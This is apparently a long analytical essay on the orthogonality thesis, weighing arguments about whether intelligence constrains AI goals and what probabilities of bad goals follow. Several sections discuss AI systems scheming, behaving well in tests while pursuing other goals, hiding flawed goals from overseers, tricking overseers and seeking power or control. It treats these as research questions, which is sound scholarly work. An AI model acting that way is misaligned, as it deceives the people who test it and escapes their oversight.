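The large number of possible minds isn't enough to establish even the existence claim. One critic of the entry compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. No whole number does, even though there are infinitely many, because a theorem rules it out. A similar theorem about minds might show that high intelligence restricts goals.

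Suppose there is no such theorem, and each possible mind has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of combining great intelligence with a love of paperclips. Since 2 to the power 1,000,000 is about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰, we should expect about 10³⁰⁰⁰³⁰ minds that combine them. The space of designs is so large that at least one such mind almost certainly exists in it, even though only about one mind in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is like that.

Yudkowsky replied to the critic that the size of the space was only an early argument and that later ones are stronger. A mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will get its sums wrong, but a mind that wants paperclips can see as well as we can that science, food and allies would help it make them. He also argues that it would keep its goal, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. The critic accepted that such agents would try to preserve their goals, but pointed out that this doesn't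 show that they could become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. To support that claim, Yudkowsky relies on agents that researchers have specified, whose goals can be set freely.

### The exceptions

Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky each set some goals aside, and their lists overlap.

| Exception | Example | Why the combination fails |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that undo intelligence | Wanting to be much less efficient | The agent would not stay intelligent for long |
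| Other goals about the agent's own intelligence | Proving the Gödel statement of the being one would be if one were more intelligent | Each gain in intelligence moves the target |
| Goals too complex to represent | A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down | The agent could not consult its own goal |
| Complex goals in simple minds | Giving a thermostat a full set of human values | The mind has too little memory |
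| Goals that dictate the agent's reasons | Making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips | The goal concerns how the agent thinks, as well as results |

(A Gödel statement is a true statement that a given formal system of reasoning cannot prove, and a stronger system has a new one of its own.)

The fourth exception limits only unintelligent agents, so it doesn't weaken the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. An agent that wants to be stupid is a borderline case, since Armstrong allows that it might start at any level of intelligence. He excludes it because it would not stay at that level, and because it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent.

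Impossible tasks need not count as exceptions to the thesis. Armstrong thinks an intelligent agent could want to disprove a basic rule of logic, and would look for a contradiction in logic itself. Yudkowsky's version covers only tractable goals, so it doesn't apply to tasks we couldn't work out how to do for any payment.

The list is short, but the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon objected in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) that it rules out a great deal. Bostrom's 2012 paper had called the constraints "weak". Cannon replied that limits on memory and processing rule out innumerable goals that an agent could not comprehend, and that logic and physics rule out innumerable others that would undermine themselves. He noticed that *Superintelligence* (2014) dropped the word "weak", though the thesis still covered "more or less any" goal. In his view, the qualifications, taken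 strictly, defeat the thesis.

Cannon's point about self-undermining goals concerns which goals an agent could keep. It does not refute the claim that an agent with such a goal could exist for a time, but it matters for predicting what a machine will do over many years. His point about complexity directly challenges "more or less any", though how much it weakens the claim depends on what share of goals is too complex.

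### Most preference orders have no description

A reader of Armstrong's online draft gave an argument that makes the share as large as possible. The argument treats a final goal as a preference order, a ranking of all possible states of the world from best to worst. It requires infinitely many states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.

We can pair the states, s₁ with s₂, s₃ with s₄, and so on, and consider only the rankings that place both states in each pair above both states in every later pair. These rankings differ only in which member of each pair comes first. If we write 0 when the lower-numbered state comes first and 1 when the higher-numbered one does, every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s gives a different ranking.

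No list, even an infinitely long one, can contain all these sequences. Given any list, we can construct a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. This sequence differs from every entry, so it is not on the list. Mathematicians call such a collection uncountable.

Descriptions, by contrast, are countable. A description is a finite string of characters from a fixed alphabet, so if we list all the one-character strings, then all the two-character strings, and so on, we eventually reach any given description. Each description picks out at most one ranking. Some rankings therefore have no description, and a finite machine could not have one of these as its goal because it could not store the ranking.

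To see how many goals this removes, we need a measure. Suppose we choose a ranking by tossing a fair coin for each pair. The chance of getting any particular ranking is ½ × ½ × ½ and so on for ever, which is 0. The rankings with descriptions form a list, and a list of zeros adds up to 0. If X is again the set of impossible goals and G is now the set of all these rankings, then:

m(X) / m(G) = 1

On this measure, all goals are impossible except for a set of size zero. The coverage reading, which says that only a small share of goals are impossible, is therefore false if "goal" means any preference order at all. We could make it true by choosing a measure that gives weight only to goals with descriptions, but that would be another way of excluding the other goals.

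Assuming finitely many states does not help much. A world of 300 switches, each on or off, has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A typical ranking of those states has no pattern that would shorten it, so writing it down would take more than 10⁹² bits. Nearly all preference orders over even this tiny world are therefore too large for any physical agent to store.

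Armstrong's restriction to goals "of feasible complexity" is therefore essential. Suppose an agent can use descriptions of at most B bits. There are 2ᴮ⁺¹ − 1 such descriptions, counting the empty one, so the number of goals is finite and we can calculate shares by counting. Goals that are too complex are excluded from both the numerator and the denominator. As far as anyone has shown, the goals that remain in X are mostly about the agent's own intelligence.

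Whether those exceptions are few is a matter of judgement. Suppose a clause such as "and make yourself stupid" takes 100 bits. Adding it to any goal at least 100 bits shorter than the length limit gives a spoiled goal that still fits. Spoiled goals therefore make up at least about one in 2¹⁰⁰, or one in 10³⁰, of all goals within the limit. Armstrong gives no upper bound. His examples make it plausible that such goals are unusual, but he does not calculate how unusual.

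The reader who raised the problem suggested instead that the thesis should claim only that if an agent with a given goal is possible, a much more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. This avoids the indescribable goals, because no agent has one to begin with. This version would still need an exception for goals like wanting to be stupid.

Either repair leaves the thesis broad enough for Bostrom's purpose. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is a short description. Human values may be very complicated, but they fit in human brains, so they should also fit in a machine as large as a brain. The restricted thesis covers the goals people hope for and the goals they fear, and most of what it excludes is rankings that nobody could state.

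### Would a general intelligence reconsider its goal?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different kind of objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. But they think the argument for danger also needs a machine that humans can't control, and that such a machine would need general intelligence, the broad ability people have. An agent with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. If so, the argument's two premises use "intelligence" in different senses and don't jointly support its conclusion.

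They illustrate this with a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider the line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary.

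Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the question conflates two meanings of "accessible". In the weak sense, a thought is accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true. Everything that humans can consider would be accessible to a superintelligence in this sense. In the strong sense, the machine must also be able to conclude that the thought is true. More intelligence can make a false thought less accessible in the strong sense, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, and a very intelligent machine would see this.

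The reply depends on what "better" means. Häggström argues, as Bostrom did, that a paperclip maker would judge any change of goal by the number of paperclips that would result, and so would usually keep its goal. He describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips. On this view, even that change comes from instrumental reasoning, and Häggström doubts that there is any other kind of intelligence.

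Häggström concedes that one of his replies assumes part of what he is defending. When a biologist asked why the machine couldn't simply see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. That reply assumes that such a goal can be stable. The assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and is sceptical of it but does not claim to refute it.

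There is also a middle position, which Häggström credits to a suggestion from Armstrong. Suppose that an AI's goal changes as the AI reflects, and eventually settles. The goal could settle almost anywhere under the orthogonality thesis and in only one place under the Tall Order, but there might instead be an intermediate number of stopping points. Developers would then have some freedom, though less than the thesis suggests, because they would have to start the AI near a good stopping point.

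Dung disputes the link between knowing moral truths and acting on them. Strong moral internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths and about 41% towards internalism, although he thinks that people who hold the first view are less likely to hold the second. He argues that even strong internalism would not protect us. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and be completely unmoved by them. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor is making real moral judgements. If a machine explained perfectly why killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalists would conclude only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

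This is a good reply to an argument that relies only on the definition of a moral judgement. It leaves open the causal claim that the learning needed for great intelligence also tends to produce good motives. Dung says a critic would have to show that an agent must have particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He points out that programmers can train a system to do well on more or less any reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, provided that rewards are not too rare. But he considers it an open question whether this holds for the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

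### Would a separate goal make intelligence impossible?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, tries to show something close to what Dung asks for. His argument rests on the frame problem, the difficulty of telling what is relevant without examining everything. A chess player who chose among 30 moves on each of 60 turns would face 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No machine could score them all against its goal. Living things avoid the problem because their many values, such as fear and disgust, direct their attention to what matters. Heylighen argues that an agent with a single fixed goal and no such values would be overwhelmed by the possibilities.

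The arithmetic rules out any agent that checks every possibility, whatever its goal, but not one that uses shortcuts. Chess programs, whose only aim is to win, play better than any human without examining every game, because they estimate which positions are promising. Heylighen says that a searcher needs some measure of whether its next step leads in the right direction. For a paperclip maker, that measure could be an estimate of how many paperclips the step will lead to. Heylighen would answer that chess is a closed world and that such estimates are much harder to make in an open one. That makes the paperclip maker's task difficult, but it doesn't show why sympathy for people would make it easier.

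His stronger claim is about language models, which learn human values and human knowledge from the same texts. That may be a good reason to expect AI built this way to have certain goals, but it is not a reason to think other goals are impossible.

### Would every goal be equally efficient?

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano's doubts are about efficiency. He thinks an agent with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, but that we can't infer anything from this about efficiency when resources are limited.

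If having an unusual goal makes an agent less efficient, it matters whether we use Yudkowsky's threshold of 95% or Christiano's stricter standard, on which efficiency must approach 100%. Suppose the goal uses up a fixed 5 units of computing. An agent with 100 units is then 95% efficient and an agent with a million is 99.9995% efficient, so the loss becomes negligible as computing grows. If the goal instead uses up 5% of whatever computing the agent has, the agent is 95% efficient at any size, which meets Yudkowsky's threshold but not Christiano's standard.

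Christiano suggests several ways a disadvantage might persist. The most useful algorithms might be ones that optimise their own sensory signals, so an agent with goals about the outside world would have to use a constant fraction of its resources to redirect them. Or an agent might contain many internal processes that tend to multiply for their own sake. An agent that only wanted to spread its influence could let them multiply, while an agent with any other goal would have to work to restrain them.

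Christiano also thinks complicated goals might make a system less effective than simple ones would. Suppose a system gives a billionth of its storage to its goal. If the goal takes a megabyte to describe, only a part of the system with at least a million gigabytes could hold a full copy. Smaller parts would have to work without one and might serve the goal less well. A ten-byte goal would fit in every ten-gigabyte part. The system could instead store a short pointer to the goal, but he notes that even the pointer might be longer than the simplest goals.

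Yudkowsky's answer relies partly on his lower threshold and partly on the self-modifying designs, since nothing in the work on those designs suggests that efficiency favours one goal over another. Neither settles the matter, because the designs are nowhere near efficient for any goal. Christiano said that he would call the thesis "very likely" if the threshold were as low as 50%, but that he still would not be 99% certain of it. He also thought the thesis was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. If he is right, its failure would be bad news, because the goals that a powerful machine could not pursue efficiently would include the ones we most want it to have.

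## Why the possibility claim fixes no probability

Even if the thesis is true in its strong form, so that a machine of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal without a handicap, we still wouldn't know how often intelligent machines will have goals that are bad for people.

Suppose developers build AI systems at two levels of capability, ordinary and high. Each system has either a human-compatible goal or a bad goal, meaning one that is not human-compatible. We assume that all four combinations of capability and goal are possible. Each row of the table describes a different way the world might turn out and gives the chance of each kind of goal at each level of capability.

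| Case | Ordinary, compatible | Ordinary, bad | High, compatible | High, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Nearly all safe | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Better with capability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Worse with capability | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Never built | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |

Each row could have an ordinary explanation. In the "one in three" row, developers might in effect pick at random from three goals, only one of them safe. The "nearly all safe" row would result if careful developers made a mistake one time in fifty, whatever the system's capability. Goals might get better with capability if weak systems often misunderstood what their developers wanted and strong ones rarely did. They might get worse if only strong systems were capable enough to behave well in tests while pursuing a different goal.

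In the "never built" case, engineers could build a highly capable system with a bad goal, but none of them ever does. Similarly, a town could build a hospital with no doors, but we don't expect to find one. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) argues that the possibility of building a paperclip maximiser is no reason to expect that people will build one. The paper also argues that the ordinary way of training language models could lead to dangerous goals, but it gives separate reasons for that. A probability of exactly zero is unrealistic, since we can't be certain what every engineer will do, but one in a trillion would make the same point.

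The thesis is true in all five cases, because it requires only that each kind of system could exist. The chance that somebody builds a given kind of system is zero if that kind is impossible, but can be anything from 0 to 1 if it is possible. An optimist who puts the chance of a bad goal at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 90% can both accept the thesis, and neither can use it to argue against the other's estimate.

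The principle that anything possible deserves at least a little probability rules out zero but sets no minimum, so a probability of one in 10³⁰ would satisfy it.

### Why independence is not enough

Independence is the strongest claim people commonly take "orthogonal" to express. It holds in both the "one in three" and the "nearly all safe" cases, since the chance of a human-compatible goal is the same at both levels of capability. Yet a highly capable system is about 33 times as likely to have a bad goal in the first case as in the second. Independence requires the two chances to be equal but doesn't determine their value. Similarly, rain falls about as often on Sundays as on Mondays in both Bergen and Cairo, but we can't work out from this how likely rain is in either city.

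What matters under independence is the base rate, meaning how common human-compatible goals are among all the systems people build. Suppose that a fifth of all systems are highly capable. In the "better with capability" case, the share of all systems with human-compatible goals is:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.598

If highly capable systems are more likely to have human-compatible goals, someone who learns that a particular system is highly capable should raise their probability that its goal is human-compatible from about 60% to 99%. In the "worse with capability" case, the same discovery should lower that probability from a base rate of 74% to 10%. Under independence, the probability stays at the base rate.

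An argument from independence to disaster must therefore get its low base rate from somewhere else. Cooper (2022), who made the motte-and-bailey charge and ran the two polls, identifies the usual source in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. People add that only a sliver of the enormous range of possible goals is compatible with human existence, so a superintelligence sampled at random would almost certainly fall outside that sliver. The base rate comes from "at random", an assumption about how systems get their goals that independence doesn't imply.

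Refuting the independence of intelligence and values would be reassuring only if intelligence were linked to values that are good for people. Heylighen calls the standard disaster scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. He argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true, but what a mosquito learns also depends on what it needs, and mosquitoes bite people. Heylighen does offer a reason to expect a link to good values in language models, which learn from human writing, but that is a different argument from the one about evolution.

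In the "worse with capability" case, intelligence and goals are closely linked, and highly capable systems have worse goals than in any other row. Christiano (2015), whose doubts were about efficiency, similarly warned that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news.

### The premise that each conclusion needs

People draw conclusions of very different strengths from the thesis. Let q be the chance that a highly capable system has a bad goal. We can then say which values of q each conclusion requires, and in which of the five cases it would be true.

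| Conclusion | What it requires | Cases in which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| "Intelligence alone is no guarantee" | Nothing beyond possibility | All five |
| "The risk is not negligible" | q above a stated minimum, such as 0.001 | All but "never built" |
| "Its goals will probably be bad" | q above 0.5 | "One in three" and "worse with capability" |
| "Its goals will almost certainly be bad" | q close to 1, such as 0.99 or more | None |

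The first conclusion is true even in the "never built" case, where every highly capable system is safe because of what its builders chose to do. The systems' intelligence would not have prevented a different choice.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of how advanced AI might affect growth and human survival, draws the modest conclusion that we shouldn't expect intelligence itself to ensure that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it wants what we want it to want. The possibility reading is enough to support this. But the study also lists the thesis first among six reasons why alignment is hard, which goes further than the thesis does. Alignment isn't hard just because it won't happen by itself, any more than baking is hard because bread doesn't bake itself. If alignment is hard, the reasons must be among the others on the study's list, such as the danger that a system's goals will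 drift from those its trainers specified.

The second conclusion needs a minimum probability, which depends on the stakes. A 2% chance of a dull evening is negligible, but few people would board an aeroplane that had a 2% chance of crashing. The number of systems people build also matters. Take the "nearly all safe" case, and suppose that each system's goal is good or bad regardless of the others. The chance that 35 highly capable systems all have human-compatible goals is 0.98³⁵, or about 0.49, so at least one is slightly more likely than not to have a bad goal. Real systems that share a training method would tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower that probability. A writer who says that bad goals are probable should therefore specify whether they mean in a typical system or in at least one of many.

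*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critical reconstruction of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, states the third conclusion as a separate numbered premise, that an intelligent machine's goals will probably not match human values. Stating it separately helps readers see that it needs its own support. The reconstruction infers that AI poses a great risk from this premise, not from the mere possibility of bad goals.

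In the discussion of *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom*, the AI researcher Belrose (2024) says she thinks Bostrom himself commits the fallacy of inferring probability from possibility in two chapters of *Superintelligence*. Otherwise, she thinks, he would have had little reason to bring up a claim as weak as the possibility claim. A defender answered by quoting a passage in which Bostrom repeats his claim that a machine that only calculates the digits of pi would be easier to build than one with humane values, and infers that, unless somebody makes a special effort, the first superintelligence "may" have a goal of that kind.

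The passage supports the defender on the narrow point, since Bostrom adds a premise about what is easy to build and words his conclusion cautiously. But any forecast we take from the book then depends on that premise, which the same defender rejected. The defender also thought Bostrom should have explicitly warned readers against the fallacy. Even if the premise is true, ease of construction is a guide to what people will build only if they don't care much about the difference between the easier and harder options.

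A similar disagreement arose in the comments under *orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post. One commenter defined the thesis as the claim that, for any goal, there could be an advanced AI that tries to carry it out, but admitted that people who predict doom really mean something stronger, namely that a "generic human-created AI" won't have recognisably human values. Another replied that the definition was trivially true and didn't show that all goals are equally likely. The word "generic" makes the stronger claim one about what people typically build, so it needs evidence about how people build AI.

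### Whether a bare possibility can serve in the argument

LessWrong readers had already argued about this in 2012. In *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, Armstrong (2012) pointed out that if every superintelligence must arrive at the true morality, its makers can do nothing to prevent it. The commenter Wei Dai replied that this may be less strange than it sounds, because the only practical ways of building a superintelligence, such as simulated evolution or copying the brains of very clever people, might severely limit its goals. Wei Dai quoted Bostrom's footnote, which says that the thesis is about logical possibility, and asked who disputed such a claim, and whether any AI researcher really thought that builders with unlimited computing power still couldn't give machines a variety of goals.

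Another commenter, TheAncientGeek, went further, arguing that the case for AI being dangerous depends on several claims all being true, so each needs a non-negligible probability. A thesis only about what is possible can't provide one. Without it, the commenter said, the argument is a "Pascal's mugging", named after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward, so that even a minute chance that he is honest seems to justify handing it over.

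Some invented numbers show why a missing probability matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, a chance q that it has a bad goal, a 50% chance that it then tries to take control, and a 40% chance that it succeeds. The chance of disaster is:

0.5 × q × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 × q

The answer is 9% with the value of q from the "worse with capability" case, 0.2% with the value from the "nearly all safe" case, and 0 in the "never built" case. We can't tell from the possibility claim which of these to use.

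A possibility claim can still answer someone who thinks that q must be 0. Suppose a philosopher is 70% confident that intelligence guarantees good goals, and thinks that if it doesn't, the chance of a bad goal is 20%. Her q is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If she becomes convinced of the thesis, she has to give up the guarantee, and her q rises to 20%. An engineer who was only 1% confident of the guarantee, but otherwise agreed with her, would go from 19.8% to 20%. The thesis changes the philosopher's estimate much more than the engineer's, but neither of them gets the 20% from it.

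Armstrong's reply to another reader suggests an answer to Wei Dai. The reader had asked who believed both that a superintelligence would have to be moral and that people could control it. Armstrong said he knew quite a few such philosophers, though he wouldn't name them. He said the argument was useful against moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, if they also doubted that AI could become very powerful. So the thesis had opponents, but most of them did not build AI.

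Cooper concludes that arguments for theoretical possibility have "virtually no bearing" on whether intelligence and goals will be related in practice. Armstrong ends his paper on the orthogonality thesis with a list of what anyone who denies it must believe, for example that nobody could build an oracle and that a superintelligence could always trick its overseers. Cooper answers that a person could reject every item on the list and still expect the motives of superintelligences to be strongly correlated, as human motives are. This seems right, because the list is evidence only against the view that all superintelligences must converge on the same goals.

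In one of Cooper's scenarios, a machine can't model social behaviour without developing some real sense of social responsibility. If doing so were strictly impossible, the thesis would be false for a wide range of goals. If it were only much harder, the thesis would be true, but most capable systems might still be socially responsible. An engineer would expect nearly the same machines in both cases.

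Cooper allows the thesis one use, which is dislodging the complacent view that intelligent agents will obviously be moral. In the example of the philosopher and the engineer, it has this use for the philosopher. "Virtually no bearing" is therefore too strong for readers who believed that intelligence guarantees morality, though it is fair for everyone else.

### How a survey of AI risk uses the thesis

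The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, survey the main arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. One is that AI systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. They consider the objection that, as AI systems reach human levels of ability, their motives may converge on something like ours, so that catastrophic power-seeking would be rare. They reply that if the orthogonality thesis is true, a system could be superintelligent without caring about human flourishing.

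This refutes the claim that motives must converge, but bad goals can still be rare if the thesis is true. In the "better with capability" case, only one in a hundred highly capable systems has a bad goal.

In their survey, Bales and colleagues give a better reply to Müller and Cannon, who expect a generally intelligent machine to examine its goals and revise them. They point to vivid historical examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without going through any such transformation. If this combination of general intelligence and dangerous goals is common among humans, they ask, why should it be unlikely in AI? Evidence about how often something has happened is the right kind for answering an objection about rarity. How far it applies to AI depends on how similar the causes of human and machine motives are, which they don't settle.

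The survey also discusses Goertzel's view that safety will depend on the particular goals future systems develop. Human intentions, technical limits and training materials will probably constrain those goals. Bales and colleagues accept that the thesis might therefore be true but irrelevant to real systems. They advise people who argue that AI will seek power to pay more attention to the goals systems are likely to have, and say that anyone with strong reasons to think future goals will be arbitrary should state those reasons more clearly. They give the same advice to some critics, including one whose results assume that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. They tell readers to treat the arguments for catastrophe as attempts to show that it is plausible, not to prove it or show that it is very likely, so their own conclusion is close to "the risk is not negligible".

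### An argument against extreme confidence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) sets out the wider argument that a tendency to seek power would make advanced AI dangerous, before turning to the question in its title. The argument begins with the claim that agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, then adds two more claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, which Tarsney uses to say that training a system to be very capable "doesn't guarantee" that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. The other, which he calls alignment difficulty, is that it is hard to give an agent the right values, or at least hard to know one has succeeded before the agent has a chance to act in the real world. Together, he says, these two claims suggest that we shouldn't be extremely confident that a new agent is safe.

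It is easier to see what each claim contributes with an example. Suppose an engineer wants to be 99.99% sure that a system has no bad goal before she releases it, and that her estimate of the chance of a bad goal, before any testing, is 2%. If intelligence guaranteed good goals, she could stop there. The thesis takes this shortcut away, so she has to test the system. Suppose that a safe system always passes her test, and that one with a bad goal passes half the time because it can often tell that it is being tested. If the system passes, the chance that it has a bad goal is:

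(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98) ≈ 0.01

She is now about 99% sure, well short of her target of 99.99%. To reach it, she would need a test that let through only about one bad system in 200. Alignment difficulty is the claim that such tests are hard to find.

The thesis doesn't supply her starting estimate of 2%. If she had good reason to start at one in a million, she would already be more confident of safety than she needed to be, whether or not the thesis is true. In Tarsney's version, the starting estimate comes from the claim about what agents tend to do by default, and the thesis only stops her from using the system's intelligence to explain the risk away. His conclusion is also milder than it may sound, since someone can be less than 99.99% sure that a parcel is safe without thinking it probably contains a bomb.

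Tarsney does not endorse the whole argument. He is unsure how much weight to give it, in particular because it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard. He mentions other philosophers who think agents built on language models will be easier to align than those trained by reward alone.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that some systems will probably learn goals a little different from the intended ones, and that these errors may escape detection, partly because a system with bad goals may have reasons to hide them. But it says that "more must be said" to show that the errors will be large enough to lead to catastrophe. The "bad" columns of the table at the start are for goals that would be disastrous if a very capable system pursued them. A customer-service program that flatters people too much has a flaw in its goals, but it belongs in a "bad" column only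 if there is reason to think that more capability would make the flaw disastrous.

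## Assigning probabilities to goals without knowing how a system is built

Many people who expect advanced AI to have bad goals rely on the inference Cooper identified. They reason that because only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with humans, an AI has only a tiny chance of getting one. Robert Miles, whose comment Cooper gave as an example of reading too much into the thesis, asked "why should we believe we will hit the target?" unless we have a specific reason to think we will be sampling from a tiny section of an enormous space.

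The word "sampling" suggests that building an AI is like drawing a goal from a hat. Let H be the set of human-compatible goals. The random-draw argument then has two premises:

1. H is a tiny share of all goals by some reference measure m, meaning a measure that we choose without information about how anyone builds the system.
2. The goal distribution, meaning the probabilities with which a real way of building AI produces each goal, gives H about the same probability as m does.

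The orthogonality thesis plays only a small part in this argument. Suppose H is a millionth of all goals by m. If high intelligence ruled out half of all goals, all of them bad, H would still be only two millionths of the rest. Intelligence would have to rule out all but about a millionth of the bad goals to give H an even chance. On the coverage reading, it rules out far fewer. The thesis therefore protects the argument from one objection, but we need other reasons to believe either premise.

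### Making every goal equally likely

The most obvious reference measure, which gives every goal the same probability, doesn't exist if a goal is something that a finite description can pick out. There are infinitely many such goals, and we could put them all in a list. The probabilities have to add up to 1, but if each goal has probability c, they add up to infinity when c is greater than 0 and to 0 when c is 0.

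We could instead go down the list and track the share of goals that are human-compatible, but the result depends on the order. There are infinitely many human-compatible goals, such as looking after people while keeping exactly n marbles in a jar, for every number n, and infinitely many bad ones. We can therefore list every goal exactly once in a repeating pattern of one human-compatible goal followed by 999 bad ones, and the share settles at 0.1%. We can also list the same goals with 999 human-compatible ones for every bad one, and the share settles at 99.9%.

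Goals that vary continuously avoid this problem, since a number between 0 and 1 can have a uniform distribution. Suppose an agent cares about human welfare and paperclips, gives welfare a weight w between 0 and 1, and has a human-compatible goal if w is above 0.9. If w is uniformly distributed, the chance that the goal is human-compatible is 0.10.

Spreading probability evenly over agents' weights gives different results from spreading it evenly over how they would spend their resources, even when the agents are the same. Suppose an agent values spending a fraction x of its resources on people at w√x and spending the rest on paperclips at v√(1 − x), with the weights scaled so that w² + v² = 1. It does best when x = w². If w is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it is above 0.9 is 0.1. If the agent's best x is uniform instead, the chance that w is above 0.9 is the chance that x is above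 0.81, or 0.19.

A forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), compares arguments about AI goals to Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then pick a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a point at random along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle. The post concludes that "random" has no meaning until we know something about how the chord is chosen.

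### When every sensible measure gives a small share

Going from 0.10 to 0.19 would reassure nobody. A defender of the random-draw argument can say that H is tiny on every sensible measure, even if its exact size varies. A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* similarly argued that almost any way of spreading probability over minds makes friendly goals rare, unless we put very specific information into it.

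The arithmetic supports this reply if a goal has to get many separate things right to be safe. Suppose a hundred weights like w must each be above 0.9. If the weights are independent, the chance that they all are is 0.1¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰, on the first measure and 0.19¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷², on the second. These chances differ by a factor of about 10²⁸, but both are so small that the difference has no practical importance.

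But we can multiply the chances like this only if getting one weight right makes the others no more likely to be right. The blog post *counting arguments and ai* criticises calculations about evolution for making the same assumption when they treat every protein or body part as unrelated to every other. Hands and feet have basically the same bones in a different arrangement, and the proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% similar. If an agent got all hundred weights from one source, such as a general concern for people, the chance that they are all right could be close to the chance that one of them is. Whether the weights have a common source depends on how the agent is built, which a reference measure leaves out.

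### The principle of indifference

The usual justification for treating goals as equally likely is the principle of indifference, under which outcomes get equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise this principle while attacking an argument about scheming, where an AI behaves well during training to pursue other ends later.

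In a report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument that a model needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward without scheming, while a very wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme and still earn high reward. On this argument, there are in a sense "more" schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to select one.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of Carlsmith's argument. A neural network is trained to reduce its errors on a set of examples. It could do this by learning to give the right answer to every example and the wrong answer to everything else, which is an extreme case of overfitting. There are vastly more ways to overfit than to learn the real pattern, so by Carlsmith's reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

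In one experiment, a network learned to add two numbers, each below 10,000. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers to each, so there are 19,999 to the power 100 million possible functions from sums to answers. The training set had 992 sums. Of the functions that get those 992 right, a fraction of about 10 to the power −185,000,000 also get more than half of the others right. Yet networks trained on such problems do learn to do sums they have never seen.

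Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, deliberately trained networks to do badly on data outside the training set. These networks had nearly perfect scores on the training data and did no better than chance elsewhere. Their parameters were also usually close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. So ordinary training avoids overfitting networks even though they vastly outnumber the good ones.

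This convincingly refutes the general rule that the more numerous kind of outcome is the more likely one, but it doesn't show that training will produce good goals. Belrose and Pope conclude that we should put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. A bad argument for scheming is not evidence against it, so an estimate that low depends on their separate claims about what training favours, such as functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. They sketch these claims only briefly.

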